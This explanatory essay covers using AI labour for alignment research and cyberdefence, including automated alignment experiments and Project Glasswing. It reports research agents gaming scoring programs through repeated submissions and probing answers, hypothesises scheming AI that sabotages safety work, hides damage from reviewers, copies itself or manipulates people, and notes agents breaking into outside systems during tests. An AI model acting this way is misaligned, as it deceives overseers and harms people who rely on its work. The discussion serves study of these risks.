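Wiblin suggested that alignment is the worst job to give an AI that people do not trust, because they could not tell whether it was helping or undermining them. Cotra replied that the problem is not necessarily smaller in other defensive work. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have reason to do biodefence badly. It would also have reason to weaken tools that help people think, since people who thought more clearly might realise it was misaligned. In all defensive work, checking everything the AI does slows progress, but checking little may give AI the power to take over.

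Checking an AI's research is hard even when the AI has no hidden aims. It may cheat, for instance by getting round the tests of its code, or produce something that nobody knows how to judge. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty depends on the kind of research. For much capability research, people need only see whether a number went up. A lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people can ask whether an experiment supports a hypothesis and what else the hypothesis predicts. Conceptual research, such as arguing about how a future superintelligence would behave, has no such test, so people can judge it only by thinking about it. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is any good.

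People can also judge work by who produced it. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because competent, honest professors wrote it. Evidence of competence and honesty is harder to get for AI. Carlsmith would therefore make the most of the alignment research that people can test, and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. In one experiment he proposes, researchers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who know little string theory could use the model to reproduce them.

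Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that such a plan is safe. In the version they criticise, a developer first builds AI agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirms that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that even agents that are not scheming could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because alignment research involves many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. The developer might then release misaligned AI unintentionally. Under their definition, an agent can also cheat on individual tasks without counting as scheming.

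Suppose AI researchers run a thousand sound tests of a new model and omit the one that matters. A reviewer can check each test, but the omission is much harder to notice. Carlsmith also thinks work without clear tests is the hardest to check. The disagreement is over whether progress on the testable questions will make the rest checkable in time. Experiments in which AI does alignment research have only begun to provide evidence on this.

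Deliberate sabotage would make matters worse. Carlsmith compares it to reviewing the work of an employee who secretly wants the company to fail. The employee may hide damage that will appear only long after the review, so checks that catch honest mistakes or ordinary cheating are not enough. A scheming AI might also withhold good work, so people would lose its help even if they caught every flaw. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and the first AI that can automate alignment research may resemble them if it arrives soon. Otherwise people would have to detect and prevent scheming, or get good work from AI that schemes against them. He finds the second option frightening. He would want it to be temporary, with enough checks on the work and enough security around the AI, and would use it to develop AI that does not scheme.

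An AI worker can also do harm outside its task, by copying itself to other computers or manipulating the people around it. The danger varies with the job. Carlsmith considers work on cybersecurity or forecasting easier to check than conceptual alignment research, but using AI to enforce limits on AI by military means could be unusually dangerous. Even AI that behaves well may leave people dependent on it and less able to understand the world. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work from early systems they do not fully trust. If they can't, she thinks people will have to solve the problems without AI's help, and the world will be in a bad position even if it slows down a lot.

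### Whether companies would make the shift

Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that AI companies never redirect much labour. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. That might still exceed its human safety staff, but it would be 0.1 percent of its AI labour. Wiblin notes in his summary that no company had committed to a figure for this period. The 12 percent that Anthropic later reported for safety in its AI-led R&D is 120 times Cotra's hypothetical share. But she is worried about a period when competition will be fiercer, because a company that slows down may never catch up.

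The companies can also use their AI labour to make ordinary goods and services, which is what most customers want to pay for. People spend little of their income on biodefence now, and cheaper labour may not change that. A company's leaders might also try to build a lead large enough to challenge governments. Cotra calls this evil but does not rule it out.

Wiblin asked whether the companies could sign a contract under which each spends perhaps half its compute on protection, so that none loses ground to the others. Cotra expects such a contract to run into big antitrust problems. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they make or how fast they improve it, and the lawsuit against four AI companies alleges that kind of agreement. A government could grant an exemption or coordinate the companies itself. But a law requiring half of all compute to go to safety would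 need a definition of safety research and auditors who understood the research well enough to check every team's work. Cotra does not think regulators have that expertise yet.

The pressure to race may be weaker than it looks. In an example from Carlsmith, a country expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to rush, it will rush too, since that lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent and puts it in charge if things go well. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so it has good reason to hold back too. If both countries see the odds this way, each mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back. The same reasoning could apply to companies, but it fails if even one of them thinks the danger is imaginary.

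Cotra doubts that a large company can change direction suddenly, so she hopes each will start early and steadily raise the share of its AI labour that goes to safety as AI improves. Wiblin added that a company that had not planned ahead might debate the move until it was too late. But a gradual rise takes years. A safety share that starts at 6 percent and doubles annually reaches 48 percent after three years. If the window opens after one year, the share is only 12 percent and the company still has a large jump to make.

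Carlsmith also warns that people may try to automate safety work too soon and waste time on tasks that a slightly better model would do far more efficiently. He accepts that the idea of redirecting AI labour to safety work could give companies an excuse for dangerous capability research, because they could promise to make the shift later. A public schedule with figures would make that promise easier to check.

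### Buying AI labour from outside

Foundations and other outsiders could buy AI labour themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people's salaries. She thinks that within a few years most of it might do more good if spent on AI labour, either by paying to use a company's models or by renting chips. This could mean keeping billions of dollars ready for the window and then spending them very quickly, much as MacAskill and Davidson propose for donors in general.

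To be ready, a funder has to know which of its projects AI can do. Cotra would repeatedly test whether AI can do grantees' work, track spending on AI separately from other grants, and ask whether AI's share of spending was rising fast enough. If AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, the funder might shift towards mathematical approaches to safety.

Deciding to spend may be harder. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually proposed a grant, which then went through two to four layers of approval. That process does not suit a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour. Wiblin imagined a foundation dithering for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra thinks the decision would be easier if AI already did much of the foundation's own work, because the staff would have seen how useful it was. It would be harder if AI excelled at mathematics and some kinds of manufacturing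 but still made horrible mistakes in grantmaking.

The AI companies may also refuse to sell. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company keeps its best systems to itself and releases products only slightly better than its rivals'. A company that does sell may charge a very high price, because it could use the same chips to train its next model. A funder can protect itself against high prices by owning chips, renting them to businesses in ordinary times and taking them back when the window opens. It would still need a deal to run the latest models on them. Shares in Nvidia or other companies that profit from AI are a simpler hedge, though they don't help if the AI company won't sell at any price. If the price of compute triples, the funder can buy as much as before if its shares also triple, and a third less if they only double.

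Cotra expects the market to be fairly open when the window begins, with the leading companies within about a month of each other, but it may not stay open. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a company's growth rate might rise from 2 percent to 4 and then 8, and whichever company reaches each stage first pulls further ahead. A leader with close rivals has investors who want sales, but one with a long head start could do without customers for a while. A funder with many chips might then have only an older model to run on them.

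## Alignment: experiments in which AI does the research

Moving AI labour to alignment helps only if AI systems can advance alignment research. In 2026 researchers began to test this by giving AI agents (models that run code and experiments on their own) a research problem and several days to work on it. The agents did very well when a computer could score their results, and badly when they had to decide what counted as a good answer.

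### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI that is more capable than they are. Some of the answers they train it on will be wrong, so they need it to do better than its teachers. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model teaches a larger one in place of a human. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot replies after training on the teacher's choices, many of which were wrong.

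The measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60 percent of the time, and the student would reach 80 percent if trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 70 percent after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel for five days reached 0.97, which means their student did almost as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

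The agents had several advantages. They started with the code for the human-tuned methods, and when Anthropic announced the result in April 2026, it described the agents' five days of work as following the humans' seven. The agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for seven days would have worked 112. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed a single answer and used the change in score to learn which answer was correct. The 0.97 may therefore overstate how well the method would do on fresh data. Capping submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

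Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers also tested a third idea, which had scored 0.78 on the original task, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production training system. This was the only test at production scale, and it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers had tried only one way of eliciting the larger model's own judgements, and they suspect it was not a good one.

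People also contributed more than the score reflects. They chose the problem, built the tests and gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few approaches and did worse.

### Ten known failures

A score of this kind exists for many familiar faults in AI models. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (March 2026) reported an agent that made models less likely to flatter users or show political bias. In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) set agents to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), power seeking, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

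For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

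Each failure had three to five public tests. A new method's score on each test was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

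The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better in conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one test, the gains did not carry over.

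This is stronger evidence than the 0.97 figure. The agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could not work out the answers one at a time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded them. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the researchers coded and scored each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both scored above zero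 and passed the capability check. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not revise them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and the scores were noisy, so the best score was partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the typical scoring error was three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. The human participants may also not have been the strongest alignment researchers. In its summary, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent. The 20 percent figure appears to average all the human ideas, although the best of them closed at least half the gap.

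The study also does not show that the agents could do without human research. Giving an agent one of the human ideas as a starting point did not improve its results, but every agent had already read a survey of the published literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and in a small test, removing the survey lowered the sycophancy score from about 29 to 21 percent. The agents mostly adapted and combined known methods, very quickly and at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid each person.

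Another test is directly relevant to the plan to have each generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap across the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72 percent. However, the same kind of automated audit both guided the work and measured the result, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

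Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve the models' general capability. The narrower title fits the evidence better because the agents needed a test for each failure before they could start. There is no test for a failure nobody has noticed, and a failure that is rare and minor in today's models may become dangerous in later ones.

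### Research without a score

Much research begins with a question and no agreed way to score the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data a model receives differs from the data it was built for. The agent for each question had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude models, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

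They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about failures beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas.

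The agents failed when those hypotheses ran into problems. The one studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The one studying changed data tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts. The same mistake would be serious in safety work, where an agent might conclude that a model has no hidden goal because a few tests found none.

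Both agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent all the money in two days but produced a similar paper.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own solutions in mind. Some of the team were already known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control, and they disclose this as a possible bias. They plan to repeat the work with stronger models. But the main agents in this study and in Chen and colleagues' experiment used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the two studies' opposite results are probably due more to the kind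 of task than to the model. An agent working towards a score can find out within hours whether its last idea helped, whereas an agent with an open question has to judge whether a test failed because the idea was bad or because the test was.

### Judging whether a result is right

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing good measures, which agents can then optimise. How far this shift goes depends on how much of alignment people can measure. In Carlsmith's terms, reducing sycophancy or improving weak-to-strong supervision is work that makes a number go up, and the questions that Kirgis and colleagues chose resemble ordinary science. None of the three experiments tested conceptual research, which includes judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

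The rejected papers partly support Carlsmith's view that people can check ordinary science. The experts were confident in their verdicts, so the problem was that the agents did poor work, not that they hid its flaws. But checking the work took several days from people who had spent months on the same question. If AI produced a thousand such papers a week and each took two days to review, a company would need 400 expert reviewers.

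*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* examines mistakes that the reviewers would miss, even without deliberate sabotage. Developers cannot safely test whether a powerful AI is aligned by letting it control something important. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the powerful AI. Training can make that judgement harder, because if people reward research that looks right to them, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes they notice but not those they overlook. The AI may also make mistakes unlike human ones, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model being examined that it is being tested.

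Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance is 20 percent. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, so more AI labour would produce more studies without necessarily making the conclusion much more reliable.

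Scientists have often corrected shared errors by continuing to experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, researchers might discover a shared error only when it causes a catastrophe.

Carlsmith suggests two kinds of remedy. People can use AI to help judge a piece of research, for instance by splitting it into smaller questions or having AI systems argue about its flaws. They can also study the AI that produced it, by examining its internal workings and testing whether its good behaviour on work they can check carries over to work they can't. Automated experiments could show how well these remedies work.

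In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but gave the most damaging ones no more weight than minor complaints. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers under review were poor, so the study cannot show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* identifies problems with both kinds of remedy. Splitting up a hard question leaves smaller questions that may also need judgement, and someone still has to combine answers whose errors are related. People also can't measure whether good behaviour carries over to a task if they can't judge performance on it. Weak-to-strong supervision has the same limitation. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would let AI take on problems whose results nobody can score, but they could calculate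 the 0.97 result only because they had the correct answers.

Researchers could make progress by practising on questions whose answers are known to someone other than the judge. Non-experts could use AI help to assess work that experts have already assessed, or agents could continue research projects that people finished too recently for the results to be in the agents' training data. Success would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the same methods work on questions that no human can answer.

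Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers mostly through the kinds of experiments they already do, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He accepts that he may be wrong, and that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work for AI to learn from. The paper's objection is most serious at the end of the process, when somebody has to decide whether the evidence justifies using the next system. The experiments so far support giving AI many of the tasks that come before that decision, but not letting it make the decision.

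### The same skills in capability research

An agent that can raise a model's score for honesty can use much the same procedure to raise its score for mathematics. It reads earlier papers, proposes a training method, runs it and keeps whatever works. Kirgis and colleagues list several systems that already do this for capability, including one whose makers say it beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. Even solving the weak-to-strong problem would help both defence and capability, because a company that can train a strong model from poor feedback can also make it better at business strategy or biology.

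AI that becomes better at research does not automatically favour alignment over capability. If it makes every researcher five times as productive, safety's share of the research stays the same, but dangerous systems arrive sooner.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because capability research usually gets feedback more easily. In their experiments, they could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the tests were quick. But they expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI works for days on a task, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

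Carlsmith takes some comfort from the overlap between the problems facing capability and alignment research. AI that cheats on tests or flatters its users is a problem for both, and companies that want AI to find new medicines will need ways to judge research that has no simple score. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve problems that also hold back alignment. But the solutions could come too late if capability research speeds up first because it has many scores to measure progress.

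Suppose that work with a checkable score takes up 80 percent of the time in a capability project and 40 percent in an alignment project. If AI does this work five times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the capability project takes 36 percent of its original time and the alignment project takes 68 percent. If the company then moves enough AI labour to alignment to raise the speed of the checkable work from five to ten times human speed, the alignment project still takes 64 percent. If it instead moves in enough people to do the remaining work twice as fast, the project takes 38 percent.

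The percentages are invented, and some judgements are hard to divide among more people. But as long as AI is much better at work that can be scored, a company that wants faster alignment research has to move experienced people to it as well as AI labour. Wen and colleagues would give their agents the well-specified problems so that human researchers have more time for the vague ones.

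## Cyberdefence: Project Glasswing and the patching of software

An AI agent can check a suspected flaw in a program by running the program and seeing whether it fails. This makes finding flaws more like raising a test score than answering an open research question, and AI has become very good at it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its best model for this work, to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. This programme, Project Glasswing, is the clearest case so far of a company giving defenders a new capability first. The defenders soon found far more flaws than anyone has managed to fix.

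### An earlier contest

In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source software. According to DARPA, the finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and supplied fixes for 11. A fix took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

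A fix counts in a contest once it passes the organisers' tests, but in ordinary use somebody has to persuade the software's maintainers to accept it, and then every user has to install it.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

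In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that the partners' total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total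 were serious.

Only about 7 percent of the flaws, or over 9,300, had a patch (a released fix), according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the true share is probably higher. The survey covered only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times as large, which is plausible only if the other partners found flaws at a similar rate.

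### From finding a flaw to fixing it

The record is more detailed for open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found. The dashboard showed these totals as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
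| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

AI speeds up the first stage, finding flaws, the most. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Confirmation is slower because six outside firms have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the software's maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. About 4,100 of the flaws they confirmed had not reached a maintainer. Some were already known, but many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

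Faster reporting would put more strain on open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Poor AI-written bug reports were flooding them even before Glasswing, and in May some asked Anthropic to slow down. Nearly two thirds of the reports on the dashboard went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request, which leaves the checking to people who have little time for it.

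The results of that checking vary. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October for open-source projects that opt in. They rated another six as minor and had yet to judge the other nine, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compared the flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

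How quickly flaws are patched depends heavily on who owns the code. Companies that scanned their own software with Claude Security, an Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Open-source projects were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to dashboard figures recorded by the security site Openwall (2026). Between then and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 150 more a week and maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

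### Testing and installing the fix

AI can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. But a patch can break something else or, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) points out, introduce a new flaw, so somebody has to test it. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its own engineers finish testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Customers get protection sooner but take on some of the risk.

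The number of patches is also growing quickly. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft released nearly 1,100 security fixes in November 2026 and more than 5,100 in the year to that point, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Each organisation that uses the software has to decide which fixes to install first and check that they don't disrupt its work. Roughly 95,000 flaws entered the public catalogue in 2026, but only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. An overloaded hospital can start with that list, although a flaw is added only after someone has exploited it.

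Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, whether or not anyone installs it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security code used by billions of devices, that could have let an attacker imitate a bank's website convincingly. The maintainers have fixed it, but the makers and owners of those devices still have to install the new version. Some connected devices stay in service for 20 years. Others can't be secured with a patch and have to be replaced. SonicWall, for example, has told customers to replace an older generation of its firewalls immediately. Replacing them takes money and new equipment, which AI labour cannot supply.

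### Whether Glasswing is mostly marketing

The security expert Bruce Schneier suspected something was wrong with Anthropic's early figures and objected, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that the company was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. VulnCheck has asked whether the programme was an overhyped marketing campaign. In November it found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 findings, and called this a staggering failure.

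That comparison makes the programme look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 are possible flaws that nobody has reviewed or reported, so maintainers have had no chance to fix them. The ledger also covers fewer patches than the dashboard. According to the dashboard, maintainers have patched 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, twice the share in May. This is still a poor result, and Garrity is right that the two sets of figures don't agree. VulnCheck has a commercial interest, since it sells help deciding which flaws to fix first.

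VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. But attackers use few flaws of any kind, and the low number could mean either that these flaws were unimportant or that defenders fixed them in time.

Some of Anthropic's secrecy is justified, because publishing a flaw before users have the fix would put them at risk. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so outsiders can later check that it has not altered the details. The fingerprints do not show whether the findings matter. Mozilla's 271 fixes are better evidence that the model is useful, though they do not rule out a commercial motive, since partners have to pay for the model when their credits run out.

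### Deciding who gets access

*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) observes that access by invitation departed from how companies had released their leading models. The invitations favoured large companies, most of them American. Anthropic argues that these organisations maintain code on which billions of people rely, so a fix to one product can protect users everywhere. But a fix to Firefox does not protect a booking system that a hospital wrote for itself. About 200 organisations had the best tools by June, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need them.

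In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access. The first covers defensive work, and regional hospitals, town utilities, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The second is open only to organisations and adds authorised tests that imitate an attack. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members at this level.

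Anthropic tested the levels on 50 simulated attack tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5. The ordinary version refused every task. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks at the first level and none at the second, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. The levels thus separate attack work from other work, but the test did not measure how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate defence.

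OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it classified on 1 September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. It began a gradual release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the Free Press Journal, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Limiting customers' access does not prevent every danger, since both companies' agents broke into outside systems during the companies' own tests in 2026.

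The US government has also set up a way for developers to give it early access to their models. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the release of Mythos and OpenAI's announcement of an earlier system, GPT-5.5-Cyber, changed the administration's approach to AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as a voluntary partnership to find and fix software flaws. The order states that it is not intended to require developers to get a licence. A developer may give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. TechTarget questions how voluntary the arrangement will be for companies that want government contracts.

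### Is the head start long enough?

Early access protects people only if they install a fix before attackers can find the flaw with a similar model. The head start therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to find, confirm and report the flaw, release a fix and get users to install it.

The head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model without effective safeguards, so a developer can release its own model to the public without ending the head start if its safeguards work. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which is 8 to 14 months after Glasswing began. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. If Mythos Preview fits that pattern, the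 head start would be shorter, and attackers would get an equivalent between early August and early November 2026.

The table compares two possible timetables, in days. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The industry usually waits 90 days before making a flaw public. If a patch comes sooner, it waits about 45 days after the patch so that users can install it. The other figures are illustrative.

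| Step | Company fixing its own product | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 30 |
| Confirm and report it | 5 | 45 |
| Write, test and release a fix | 14 | 90 |
| Install the fix | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 94 | 210 |

A four-month head start is about 122 days, and a seven-month one is about 213. The company finishes within even the four-month head start. The volunteer project finishes almost three months after the four-month head start ends and only days before the seven-month one does.

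The actual record for open-source software is worse. Even if all 629 patches on the dashboard on 2 November were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have been open, 209 days after Glasswing began. Even allowing for mistaken reports and unrecorded patches, a seven-month head start was probably too short to patch most of them. The two-week average in the table looks better because it could cover only flaws that already had a patch, and in May that was 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported.

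Releasing a fix can help attackers, because they can use the change to find the flaw. Google reported in November that at least one group no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security. Users who take 45 days to install a fix may therefore be in more danger during that time than they used to be. The US cybersecurity agency gave federal bodies three days to install the fix for one flaw in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, that attackers were already using.

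Defenders with early access may not be the only ones who know about a flaw. VulnCheck describes a case in which another company, AISLE, found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. The OpenSSH developers have seen researchers independently find the same flaws that AI tools had found, and now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Attackers without a model as strong as Mythos Preview may also find some of these flaws.

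In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful and think defenders may be able to keep the advantage in cybersecurity. They cite Glasswing and the government's 30-day programme as ways to patch flaws before attackers have the same capability. Their case is most convincing for companies that control both their code and its updates. Thirty days alone is too short for either timetable in the table, but the trusted partners' own period of access and the lag before attackers catch up would give defenders more time.

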